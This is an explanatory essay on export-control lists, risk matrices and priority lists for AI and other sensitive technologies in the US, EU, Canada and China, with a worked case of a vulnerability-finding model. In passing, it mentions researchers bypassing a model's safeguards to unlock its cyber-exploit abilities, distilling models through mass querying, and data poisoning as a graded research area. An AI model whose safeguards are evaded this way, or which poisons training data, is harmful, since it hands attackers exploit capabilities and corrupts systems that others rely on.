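# Risk matrices for sensitive technologies: how agencies decide which AI capabilities to restrict, and how they revise the lists

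## What sensitive-technology lists are and who keeps them

A sensitive-technology list is a government's official record of the goods, software and know-how it considers too dangerous or too valuable to let pass freely to foreigners. Most large economies keep at least one. The older lists developed around physical goods such as reactor parts, machine tools and missile components, which an inspector can find and measure. Section 1758 of the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires a continuing process to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies". Since then, governments have been trying to fit artificial intelligence into lists they built for goods.

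### Why a state restricts technology

The most obvious reason to restrict a technology is to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from enemies. Much of what an army needs is also sold to civilians, so most of the difficulty is with *dual-use* technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls dual-use exports and attaches coded reasons to the items it controls. BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* lists fourteen codes, including national security, missile technology and nuclear nonproliferation, but also crime control, short supply and "surreptitious listening".

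China's reasons are broader still. Its commerce and science ministries may stop an export to protect national security, public morality, human health or the environment, according to the *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The prohibited part of the catalogue includes rare-earth refining, satellite encryption, the making of Xuan paper for calligraphy, and the key acupuncture points for anaesthesia in cranial surgery. The last two have no obvious military purpose and look like national assets that the ministries want to keep at home. CSET's translators interpret the 2025 addition of lithium-battery technologies in a similar way, as a sign that China is confident of its lead.

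With AI, these motives are mixed. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists three benefits states seek from controlling it: lower security risks, military advantage and protection for their own AI industries. A control can serve one of these aims and damage another. A control meant to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation fails as soon as another country supplies it, while one meant to protect an industry can fail much sooner by driving away the industry's foreign customers.

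### Control lists, risk matrices and priority lists

A *control list* is a legally binding list of individual items. An exporter who ships a listed item without a required licence (government permission for that transaction) breaks the law. BIS keeps the US Commerce Control List, in which every entry has a five-character code. In 3A001, the 3 stands for electronics, one of ten categories, and the A stands for equipment, one of five groups (D is software and E is technology). The remaining digits indicate the reason for control and the entry's place in the sequence.

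Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the destination as well as the item's code. The exporter reads the reasons for control in the entry, then turns to the Country Chart, a table with countries down the side and reasons across the top. An X where the two meet means that a licence is required unless an exception applies. In a BIS example based on an imaginary entry, an exporter wants to send $10,000 worth of goods to Chad. The goods are controlled for national security and anti-terrorism. Chad has an X in the relevant national-security column but none in the anti-terrorism column, and one X is enough to require a licence. The exception for low-value shipments doesn't apply because its limit for this entry is $5,000. A second exception is available for the entry, and the exporter must check its conditions before deciding whether to apply for a licence.

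An item that is not on the list may still face export restrictions. BIS labels items EAR99 if they fall under its Export Administration Regulations (the EAR) but have no entry of their own on the list. Most countries also have catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items intended for a forbidden use, such as a chemical weapons programme.

A *risk matrix* sorts items into a few grades of risk, usually colours, and assigns a level of protection to each grade. The US Energy Department grades research this way. An agency's own staff use the matrix, and it creates no licence requirement for anyone outside the agency.

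A *priority list* has no legal force. The Government of Canada's *Sensitive Technology List* names eleven broad areas, including AI and big data, whose transfer could injure Canada's defence or intelligence. Officials use it to inform foreign investment reviews, export controls and research security, but a company does not need a licence just because its product falls within one of the areas. In a commentary, DWW likened the list to the United States' Critical and Emerging Technologies List.

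A list can restrict research even if it doesn't require a licence. Canada has a separate list of sensitive technology research areas with many of the same headings, and the University of Victoria's website tells researchers to consult this one when they apply for federal funds. Researchers working in those areas lose access to federal funding if they have a continuing affiliation with a named foreign organisation, according to Academica's *Canada releases list of foreign organizations banned from federally-funded research partnerships*. Losing that funding may matter more to a university laboratory than any export licence requirement.

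Officials use "classify" both for making information secret and for finding the right entry on a control list. Both senses occur within a few lines of the US rules in *§ 734.7 Published*, from the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. There, "unclassified" technology is technology that is not secret, while software "classified under" a code belongs to the list entry with that code. The two senses have little to do with each other, since firms openly sell many listed goods. From here on, *classify* means only to make information officially secret, *listing* means placing an item on a list, and *grading* means placing it in a matrix.

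### Who keeps the main lists

Several US agencies control sensitive technologies, so finding out whether an item is controlled can mean checking more than one agency's rules. BIS keeps the dual-use list, the State Department regulates arms exports under the US Munitions List, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department control nuclear equipment and know-how, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

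The European Commission amends the EU's common list, Annex I to the dual-use regulation (European Commission, 2025). The newest version appeared in the Official Journal on 19 November 2026, according to *Check your material master*, a guide from the trade-software vendor AEB. Member states issue the authorisations, enforce the rules and may add national controls, as the information service Global Sanctions explains. In Canada, Public Safety Canada led the consultation for the Sensitive Technology List, which drew on 22 federal departments and agencies (Government of Canada, 2025).

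Most Western lists are based on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree by consensus on common lists for arms and dual-use items. The group cannot license exports or punish anyone. Its members write the agreed lists into national law, and exporters deal with the national versions. China, which is not a member, keeps a catalogue of technologies and two dual-use lists, and changes all of them on its own authority. In October 2026, according to China Daily's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), its two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue and took public comments until 15 November.

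| Jurisdiction | List | Keeper | What follows from being on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Commerce Control List | BIS | Exporter needs a licence, depending on item and destination |
| United States | US Munitions List | State Department | Exporter needs a licence under separate arms rules |
| European Union | Annex I, Regulation 2021/821 | European Commission; member states license and enforce | Exporter needs authorisation to send the item outside the EU |
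| United Kingdom | Strategic Export Control Lists | Export Control Joint Unit | Exporter needs a licence |
| Canada | Export Control List | Global Affairs Canada | Exporter needs a permit |
| Canada | Sensitive Technology List | Public Safety Canada | No licence; informs reviews and policy |
| Japan | Lists under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Exporter needs the ministry's permission |
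| China | Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export | Ministries of commerce and of science and technology | Prohibited: no export. Restricted: export only after official review |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Dual-use list and Munitions List | 42 member states, by consensus | Nothing directly; members carry the entries into national lists |

### What counts as an export

Export law covers sharing knowledge as well as shipping goods. Under the US rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a *deemed export* to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a French engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code at a desk in California, the law treats this as an export to France, and the employer may need a licence. The rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or people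 with protected status, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. It also does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and a human can hardly read.

The EAR has a major exception for published technology and software, which are generally exempt once someone has made them available "without restrictions upon their further dissemination." Posting them on an open website is enough. Fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, has a similar exemption. BIS still controls some published encryption software, as well as published computer files that a machine can use directly to make firearms. As of August 2026, the rule on published material had no similar provision to keep AI under control.

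This gives developers considerable power over whether the government can control their technology, because a listing usually cannot restrict what a firm has already published.

### Why AI fits badly into lists made for goods

A trained AI model consists largely of its *weights*, the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A firm may keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it may publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model an *open-weight model*. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Rule-writers like it because a developer can count it, but it is only a rough measure of what the model can do.

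The first difficulty is that, apart from software listed by name, control lists mostly cover software and technology through their connection to another listed item. The Wassenaar lists control software if it was "specially designed or modified" for a listed item, and technology if it is "required" for that item to reach its controlled performance. A model trained on labelled images to steer a particular listed weapon fairly clearly meets such a test. SIPRI's Brockmann points out that arms producers often label and curate their own training data, which provides evidence of the model's intended use. There is no such evidence for general-purpose models, and the same model can help with a chemistry problem and a cyberattack without being "required" for either. Brockmann thinks that most basic machine-learning algorithms would not meet the test even where the finished model did, and that a control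 broad enough to cover every widely applicable model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

The lists define technology to include "models" alongside blueprints and formulae, but the word is a weak basis for controlling AI. Brockmann allows that it could conceivably cover a trained model. But it has been in the American definition since at least 1996, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), well before anyone had such systems in mind.

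Model weights are also hard to control because they are easy to copy. A second machine tool costs about as much as the first and has to be shipped, but a second copy of a set of weights costs almost nothing and crosses a border as an ordinary data transfer, which no customs officer sees. Authorities therefore have to rely on audits and digital forensics, usually after the event. Under US rules, sending unclassified technology abroad does not even count as an export if it is protected by sufficiently strong end-to-end encryption and the sender does not intentionally store it in certain countries. That is sensible for ordinary business data, but it means that inspectors learn little from a file's movement unless they know who can decrypt it.

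Open-weight models are hard to control because of the publication rule as well as the ease of copying. BIS's first entry for model weights, 4E091, written in January 2025, covered only closed weights, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025). The practical reason, Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain a model's distribution once its weights are out. The entry therefore awkwardly left out developers who released their weights. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and does not enforce it, but provisions for 4E091 were still in the regulations in August 2026, so someone who read only the list would misunderstand the law in practice.

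Remote use is harder still, because nothing the lists describe changes hands. The weights stay on a server in the United States while customers abroad send questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program make requests of another. As Reddie puts it, capability crosses the border without the technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated the remote use of software as not being an export. But on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

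It is doubtful that existing law allows this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user of Fable never sees its weights, architecture or source code, so it is hard to say what the provider has released. The best counterargument is that a user can distil the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories do this. But a patient engineer can also reconstruct source code from object code, and the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. This comparison seems strong as a matter of law, but it is a weaker guide to the danger, because a rival who distils a model gets much of its ability without needing the original. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some members doubt BIS has that power now.

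Beijing has so far taken the opposite course from the emergency order, which required a licence to answer a foreigner's question from a domestic server. China's October draft would control the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology but not access through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Chinese firms could therefore keep selling to foreign users without a licence while the ministries monitor transfers of the models themselves.

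The last difficulty is timing. The maker of a machine tool knows its accuracy before selling it, so a list can state a figure. AI developers learn what a model can do by testing it after training, and outsiders keep learning more after release. The June order followed a report that researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and reached its full cybersecurity abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The example is imperfect, because the report revealed the weakness of the safeguards more than the existence of the ability, and Anthropic replied that the same method worked on models that had been on the market for months. The effect is much the same for the keeper of a list, since the item proved more dangerous in use than it had been on the day of release. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggested that BIS might publish a temporary entry for such models once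 it had identified the technical parameters that worried it. BIS had not published any parameters in June, though its order was in force.

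## Testing a capability against the criteria

Under the ordinary procedure, unlike with the June order on Anthropic's models, officials find a candidate, check it against the criteria Congress set in Section 1758, and hear objections before they write an entry. In eight years this procedure has produced one control on AI, which has since expired. Part of the reason is bureaucratic slowness, and part is that the criteria suit an instrument with measurable performance much better than a model that can do many things.

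### What Section 1758 requires

A technology must meet two conditions to fall under Section 1758 (text on FindLaw). It must be "essential to the national security of the United States", and it must not already count as a critical technology under other laws. Those laws cover arms, nuclear equipment, dangerous pathogens and most of the dual-use items that the United States controls by agreement with other countries. The first condition matters far more than the second, which mainly avoids duplication, but Congress didn't define "essential".

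BIS suggested a meaning for "essential" in the notice that opened the process, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). A technology might be essential because it has potential uses in conventional weapons, intelligence collection, weapons of mass destruction or terrorism, or because it could give the United States "a qualitative military or intelligence advantage". This excludes very little, since even spreadsheets have potential uses in intelligence collection, and nobody proposes to license them. In practice, officials must read "essential" more strictly than BIS's examples suggest.

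In identifying technologies, the agencies must also take three factors into account:

1. how far foreign countries are developing the technology;
2. what a control might do to its development in the United States;
3. how effectively a control would limit its spread to foreign countries.

Congress gave these factors no weights and set no minimum score. An agency may still control a technology that is sold worldwide, provided it has considered that availability. Two competent officials could therefore apply the test properly to the same item and reach different results, so anyone reviewing their decisions has to examine the reasoning.

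The evidence must come from public information, classified intelligence, BIS's advisory committees, and the files of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign purchases of American firms. Those files show which technologies foreign buyers are trying to acquire. The process must also include public notice and a comment period.

Once the agencies have identified a technology, the Commerce Department has to control it. The department has some freedom over the level of control, but it must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo. Arms embargoes count, so this includes China. The department need not require a licence where an American firm sells a finished product that it generally makes available to its customers. A company selling the same AI model to everyone could plausibly ask for this treatment, though the department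 could refuse. The section also allows interim controls. According to Mayer Brown, the department cited this power in its June letter to Anthropic.

Congress wanted other countries to adopt the same controls, since a control that one country applies alone tends to send customers to its competitors. The Secretary of State must propose every identified technology to the relevant multilateral regime, such as Wassenaar. If the regime has not added a technology within three years of the proposal, the responsible agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping the American control.

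### Who finds and assesses candidates

The Emerging Technology Division, a small part of BIS, does most of the work of testing a capability. It uses intelligence reporting and world trade data to assess an item's maturity, the American lead in it, its supply chain and its foreign availability (BIS, *Emerging Technology Division*). The division also chairs an interagency steering committee whose core members are the Defense, Energy and State Departments. BIS expects every member to submit candidates. A small group of specialists then works on each one, aiming to draft a proposed rule and, where appropriate, a proposal to a multilateral regime.

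*Emerging Technology and Foreign Technology Analysis*, by BIS division heads Gonzalez and Koren, groups the steering committee's questions under six headings: maturity and adoption, national security concerns, existing export controls, applications, the American industry, and foreign availability. Some of the questions go beyond the statute, such as whether a new control would be administratively possible and how likely partner countries are to adopt a similar one.

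Their example is the automated peptide synthesizer, a machine that assembles short chains of amino acids. Drug companies use it, but some peptides are toxins, and direct synthesis could be simpler and more reliable than producing them biologically. BIS already controlled the toxins but not the machines. The specialists found several American manufacturers in a world market of about $780 million, which includes service providers, as well as manufacturers based in Britain and Sweden. An American control alone would have done little, so BIS acted with the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons materials. In December 2024, BIS listed synthesizers that are at least partly automated and can make one millimole or more of a peptide, a capacity that manufacturers can state in a brochure.

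BIS has a technical advisory committee of up to 40 people from industry and government to identify, as early as possible, dual-use technologies that may develop over the next five or ten years. The committee can start a review itself, and did so for radiation-hardened microchips. Its make-up is less encouraging for AI, because the ten members named in BIS's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee* include professors of computer science but nobody from a company that builds leading AI models. They come from universities and from firms such as Lockheed Martin, Qualcomm and Applied Materials. Gonzalez and Koren list the committee's 2025 subjects as advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, quantum and space technologies.

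Officials looking for candidates can also start from the White House's list of critical and emerging technologies, which it updated in the *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026). One of the list's 14 areas is "Super intelligence (SI) and autonomy". The wording follows an executive order that replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal documents, as BIS explains in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The area is so broad that officials must still decide which items within it to consider.

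### Foreign availability as a test

*Foreign availability* means that a comparable item can be obtained from a source the control does not cover. BIS breaks this into four conditions, which Gonzalez and Koren list with the evidence that counts towards them. The item must be available in fact, meaning that the country concerned makes it or can get it from a third country without a comparable licence. It must come from a source outside the United States. There must be enough of it to meet the country's military needs, and officials may infer this from serial production or spare factory capacity. Its quality must be comparable, meaning that it matches the characteristics in the control-list entry and is similar in function, performance and service life.

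BIS applied the test to dry-etching equipment, which uses plasma to cut patterns into silicon wafers. Its officials visited a Chinese company that made machines matching the description on the US control list, and then a chip factory using one. In 2015 BIS concluded that foreign availability existed and lifted the national-security control. By 2023 chipmakers needed a newer kind of etching, precise to the atom, and only Wassenaar countries supplied the equipment. BIS added new controls on that equipment.

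Gonzalez and Koren conclude that, as a general rule, a control should be set above the level of technology available abroad. The rule is sensible, and the etching case shows that it can lead an agency to loosen a control as well as tighten one. But it assumes that the level abroad stays stable long enough for officials to measure it. The President may also keep a control despite foreign availability if lifting it would harm national security.

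### How Wassenaar and the European Commission choose

Wassenaar's members work from an older and narrower set of criteria, which they adopted in 1994 and last amended in 2005. Under the text in the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) compendium, a dual-use item qualifies if it is a "major or key" element in the development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities. Members then evaluate it against four further points:

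- whether it is available outside the member states;
- whether they can effectively control its export;
- whether they can specify it clearly and objectively;
- whether another regime controls it already, in which case it should not normally qualify.

The group still posts these criteria beside the lists it amended in December 2025, in *Control Lists*.

Unlike the Wassenaar criteria, Section 1758 requires American officials to consider damage to domestic industry, but it does not require a clear and objective specification of the item. The specification requirement is the hardest to apply to AI. In *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, Evans (2009) identified three assumptions behind international export controls: that states can know whom to target, can control transfers of technology, and can define the controlled items. General-purpose models make both the second and third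 assumptions harder to sustain.

Wassenaar also has a more useful idea of what "essential" means. It keeps a Sensitive List and, within that, a Very Sensitive List for items essential to the most advanced conventional military capabilities. This standard is much easier to apply than "essential to national security" because an official can identify which capability an item is essential to.

In October 2023, the European Commission used three criteria to choose areas of technology for study, set out in its *Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (2023). The first is how far a technology could transform performance across whole sectors. The second is the risk of "civil and military fusion", which covers a technology's potential to advance both domains and its possible use to undermine peace and security. The third is the risk that someone will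 use it to violate human rights. The Commission listed ten areas and recommended that member states join it in assessing four of them by the end of that year: advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnologies.

None of the three criteria concerns foreign suppliers or whether a control could be enforced. The Commission left those questions to the later risk assessment, which was meant to map chokepoints and Europe's position in each technology, and it warned against drawing conclusions about any particular measure before then. A technology can therefore rank near the top under these criteria and still be unsuitable for a licence requirement. The human-rights criterion has no equivalent in the Wassenaar criteria or in Section 1758's three factors. It covers surveillance tools that a police state would want even if they had no military use.

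### What the process has produced

In its 2018 notice, BIS asked the public to help it search 14 broad categories, from biotechnology to hypersonics. The AI and machine learning category had eleven sub-headings, including neural networks, computer vision, speech recognition, "game playing", deepfakes and AI chips. BIS described the categories as representative and asked how to define an emerging technology, which criteria to apply within each category, and how controls would affect American leadership. The notice excluded fundamental research.

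Companies objected to the list, which they saw as close to a draft control list. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology that could be used in nearly every part of the economy. Toyota warned that if the United States acted alone, firms might move their research elsewhere, and it asked for "the narrowest and most precise technical criteria", according to Roll Call's *What counts as 'foundational' tech?* The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, objected that many of these technologies had been studied for decades and were already in mass-market products. CSET (2019) put more stress on the danger to security if democratic countries lost their lead in AI. These concerns overlap, because a country can lose its lead either by letting technology leak or by driving its laboratories abroad.

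At a BIS event that Roll Call covered, a technology executive asked how the department would avoid controlling what was already free on open-source platforms. Richard Ashooh, the assistant secretary in charge, replied, "You've just summed up our challenges." Another executive asked whether BIS meant to regulate a technology's capability or only certain uses of it, since one can write a novel or a weapons manual on the same word processor. BIS has never really settled that question for AI.

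The statute's wording caused further delay. Congress referred to "emerging and foundational" technologies without defining either word, and BIS spent more than three years trying to distinguish them. BIS stopped trying in May 2022 and explained why in *Commerce Control List* (2022), a proposed rule on four marine toxins. The toxins occur in nature, which made them hard to call emerging, but the methods for synthesizing and purifying them were new. Similarly, one company may already be selling a technology that its rivals are still developing. BIS acknowledged that sorting technologies into the two classes had sometimes delayed controls, and it now calls all of them "Section 1758 technologies".

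Dropping the labels made legal sense because no provision of the statute depended on the distinction, but it drew criticism. By then BIS had listed 38 items as emerging and none as foundational, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix "Emerging" and "Foundational" Technologies Distinction*. A congressional commission had accused BIS in 2021 of failing to carry out its responsibilities, and Representative Michael McCaul feared that older but important technologies would now escape control. Besides restricting exports, a listing can require a foreign investor to notify CFIUS before buying into an American company that makes the item.

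By BIS's own count, the total is now 47 controls, the latest from December 2024. The count makes the process look more productive than it has been, because 24 of the controls are precursor chemicals that BIS added on a single day in June 2020, and four more are the marine toxins. BIS issued all 47 on just eight dates. The other 19 controls are mostly narrow, such as one on an underwater acoustic system that works below 1,000 metres at a stated sensitivity, so Toyota largely got the precision it wanted. Some of the original categories have produced no controls. BIS (2021) sought further comments on brain-computer interfaces, for example, but none of the 47 controls covers them.

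Forty-six of the controls came through the Australia Group or Wassenaar. BIS has also influenced the Australia Group's list. It proposed the marine toxins as an American control, and the Australia Group had adopted them by the time the final rule appeared.

The remaining control is the only one on AI. It covered only software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model widely used for images, to analyse satellite pictures and similar geographical data automatically. BIS imposed it in January 2020 and renewed it twice while the United States sought agreement at Wassenaar. Members did not reach consensus, and the control expired in January 2023. BIS has generally restricted AI outside the process that Congress designed for new technologies. Its much more important restrictions on AI chips are not among the 47, and neither is the 2025 entry for model weights,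 which belonged to a rule that BIS formally rescinded in November 2026.

### An AI system that finds software vulnerabilities

Suppose a member of the steering committee submits an AI system that reads a program, finds flaws the program's developers don't know about, and writes working exploits for them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 can do this, along with many other things.

The government has largely decided that advanced cyber capabilities are **essential to national security**. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets officials examine certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release under a voluntary scheme, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes advanced cyber capabilities as a focus of the review. BIS also names cyber-espionage and targeted disruption among the threats from advanced models. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, argues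 in *Mythos Danger False Alarm* that much commercial software already has exploitable flaws and that officials overstated what Mythos added to the threat.

That argument has some merit, but cost and speed matter too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that the model GLM 5.3 could develop working exploits for about $1,000 each from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. An attacker who can do that cheaply has less need for rare experts. The candidate probably passes, although the same ability helps defenders find and repair their own flaws.

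Section 1758 covers only technologies that are not already controlled. Since October 2020, BIS has controlled certain tools that bypass a device's access controls and extract its data. Wassenaar's lists have also covered software specially designed to generate or deliver "intrusion software" since 2013. A product built purely for breaking into computers may therefore fall outside Section 1758. A general-purpose model is not specially designed for that purpose, so it meets the condition, although it is harder to describe than a purpose-built product.

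**Development abroad.** Evidence on this criterion starts to weaken the case for a control. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On one AISI test of 70 tasks, including vulnerability research and reverse engineering, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI put the gap in October at six to seven months.

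Chinese open-weight models meet two of BIS's four conditions for foreign availability, since anyone can download the weights and they come from a foreign source. Quantity is hardly an issue because copies cost nothing, although an attacker still needs computing power to run the models at scale. The result therefore depends on the fourth condition, comparable quality. The Chinese models match last winter's American models but fall short of the newest.

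If BIS followed the approach from the etching case, it would set the control threshold just above the foreign level. It would then have to write the rule very quickly. The rule for the marine toxins, which were less controversial, took almost eight months to go from proposed to final, longer than the entire gap AISI measured. Unless the threshold rose automatically, foreign developers could have reached it before the control took effect.

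**Effect on development at home.** American developers would lose foreign customers under a licence requirement, and the deemed-export rule would make it harder for them to employ foreign engineers on controlled models. CEPA reports that the abrupt imposition and removal of the June controls has already made foreign buyers doubt American suppliers. That harm came partly from the suddenness, so BIS could reduce it by making a rule with notice and comment. Even a careful rule would do some harm, because the product that can find vulnerabilities is the same one most customers buy for translation, coding and office work.

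**Effectiveness in limiting spread.** Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that no American export control can keep frontier AI from spreading. The AISI figures support them if the aim is to stop the spread permanently. A control might still delay the spread, and half a year could be valuable if software makers used it to find and fix their worst flaws first. The statute does not specify whether a delay of a few months counts as "limiting the proliferation" of a technology. Such a delay would be a better reason to hold back a new model briefly than to add a permanent entry to a list.

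The Wassenaar and European criteria give sharply different results for the same system.

| Criterion | Result for the vulnerability-finding system |
|---|---|
| Wassenaar: key element of military capability | Probably met, if members accept offensive cyber operations as a capability tied to the Munitions List |
| Wassenaar: foreign availability | Counts against listing; China is not a member, and its developers publish weights only months behind |
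| Wassenaar: ability to control export | Counts against listing; weights copy easily, and remote use involves no shipment |
| Wassenaar: clear and objective specification | Counts against listing; members have agreed no measure that separates this system from a good coding assistant |
| Wassenaar: overlap with another regime | No obstacle; the other regimes deal with nuclear, missile, chemical and biological items |
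| European Commission: transformative nature | Met; it changes the cost of both attack and defence |
| European Commission: civil and military fusion | Met; software firms and armed forces want the same ability |
| European Commission: misuse against human rights | Met; exploits are what spyware needs to get into a dissident's phone |

The system meets nearly all the criteria about danger but almost none of those about whether a control would work. The European Commission used only the danger criteria, so the system passes easily there. Its priority would still depend on whether it was classed as AI or as a digital technology. The *List of 10 critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (2023) includes AI among its four urgent areas, but it puts "security and intrusion systems" under digital technologies, which is not one of the four.

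An official can make the candidate entry more likely to meet the criteria by narrowing it, but each way of doing so has a drawback. An entry limited to purpose-built hacking tools is easier to specify, but existing controls may already cover those tools, and a buyer who cannot get one can use a general model instead. An entry limited to the most capable general models would cover models with no foreign equivalent, but only for about half a year, according to the AISI and Epoch figures.

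## Grading research by colour: the Energy Department's matrix

An agency can protect research that no control list covers if it runs the laboratory doing the work. The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, according to its counterintelligence director (Tilden 2025, *Testimony of Jay Tilden*). Laboratory managers there use the Science and Technology Risk Matrix to grade unclassified research red, yellow or green before they let people from a few named countries take part in it.

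The department's deputy secretary called for the matrix in a December 2018 policy memo. It was meant to protect emerging research that was unclassified and fell outside the arms, dual-use and nuclear export rules. The current version, *The Science & Technology (S&T) Risk Matrix* (Department of Energy, 2026), still gives that purpose. Jeremy Ison, a department official, explained the reasoning to Congress, saying that "unclassified does not always mean low risk" (*Testimony of Mr. Jeremy Ison*, 2026).

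The risk is mainly economic. Berkeley Lab's *DOE's Science and Technology Matrix* (2020), a notice to staff at one of the laboratories, described the concern as research that might give other nations "unreciprocated economic value". This is nearly the reverse of the national-security test in Section 1758. In its guidance on AI, the department says the matrix leaves out security concerns such as dual-use technology "by design". But the biology section puts automated methods for "battlefield, clandestine, or defense applications" on the yellow list.

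The matrix covers six fields: quantum information, high-performance computing, AI and machine learning, batteries, biotechnology, and particle accelerators. It applies only to dealings with "countries of risk" and their nationals. In 2022 those countries were China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the department has since added Belarus. The rules cover a Chinese citizen employed at a laboratory in California, much as the deemed-export rule does.

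### What each colour means

| Grade | The department's definition, condensed | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Red ("restricted") | Sharing the work with a country of risk without vetting and approval could significantly harm critical national interests | Access management plan, enhanced vetting, approval from headquarters, review before publication |
| Yellow | The work could become red, or calls for extra vigilance | A place on a "watch list"; the laboratory decides how to monitor it and may add a plan or staff coaching |
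| Green | The work has no sensitivities for economic or international competitiveness | Nothing beyond existing rules |

A red grade depends on both the subject of the work and its maturity. Reviewers often measure maturity with technology readiness levels, a scale that runs from basic principles to a system proven in operation. Early prototypes are rarely red. The department counts only actual readiness, so a project isn't red merely because its team hopes to reach some level of performance.

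An access management plan names the responsible scientist, describes the restricted work, and explains how the laboratory will protect the intellectual property before release. Draft papers carry a controlled-information marking until the laboratory approves them, and the office that funded the work should be told before publication. The laboratory removes the marking after approval because the work is meant to be published eventually, so a red rating delays publication more than it prevents it. In 2022 the controlled designation covered the red work itself, and an appendix to the 2026 version still describes it that way, so the 2026 version contains both rules.

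The rules for yellow projects are much looser. Each laboratory sets its own process, so two laboratories could treat the same yellow project quite differently without either breaking a rule. The colours are not based on scores for likelihood or harm, although the department writes that they "quantify" risk. Having no scores does avoid the arithmetic errors of scored grids.

The public version prints only the green and yellow columns, but outsiders can guess at some of the red one. Designs for quantum computers are yellow up to 20,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), and engineering for proton beams is yellow between five and ten megawatts, so red presumably starts above those figures unless another control applies. The department's public background notes also describe some red work, including work on crop varieties that a seed company has not yet released. There is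 much less information from which to infer what AI work is red.

### The machine-learning entries

The Department of Energy's *Introduction to the Science & Technology (S&T) Risk Matrix* (2022) sorted AI research largely by purpose. Basic research on methods and algorithms was green, as was basic research on AI for control systems. The yellow entries for control systems described network isolation, annual security reviews and compliance with federal standards. These seem to describe good practice at a computer centre rather than types of research, so it's hard to see how a reviewer could have matched a research project to them.

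Applications involving biometrics or facial recognition were yellow. Several more subjects were on the watch list under the national-security heading, including the use of AI to hide an attack by imitating legitimate network activity. Data poisoning, which means corrupting the examples a model learns from, was yellow too. Methods for detecting inputs designed to fool a model were also yellow, so research on defending AI systems got the same grade as research on attacking them.

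Under all these headings, a model trained on yellow data was yellow, and research that used restricted data for training was itself restricted.

That rule survives in the current version, but the rest of the section has changed almost completely. The department now grades AI by its parts. (A *surrogate model* is a cheap approximation of an expensive simulation or experiment, and an *agentic system* carries out tasks with some independence.)

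| Entry | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Basic research of the kind scientists ordinarily publish | Methods tailored to yellow data, or applicable to it and expected to bring savings of significant economic interest |
| Software and system libraries | Code for green algorithms; routine debugging and porting | Code for yellow algorithms; code expected to run an "order of magnitude" better on commercially important hardware |
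| Data | Readily available data; standard ways of collecting it | Data that its own field grades yellow, and anything derived from it |
| Generative and surrogate models | Models of green data, simulations or experiments | Models of yellow ones; generative models whose output is yellow |
| Agentic systems | Systems that work only in green fields | Systems with targets in yellow fields |
| Standards | Standards for green fields | Standards for yellow fields; data standards expected to improve commercial AI by an "order of magnitude" |

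Nearly every yellow entry depends on the grade of the field to which the AI is applied. Only the entries on commercially important hardware and commercial data standards can make AI work yellow by themselves. The department reasons that the value of an applied model lies mostly in the application, where specialists can judge it. This works well for a model of battery chemistry, but a general-purpose model trained on public text has no single field to determine its grade, so it could stay green however capable it became. The department partly covers this gap by telling reviewers to watch for "emergent capabilities", where a model goes well beyond what its training data contained, and to consider changing the grade case by case.

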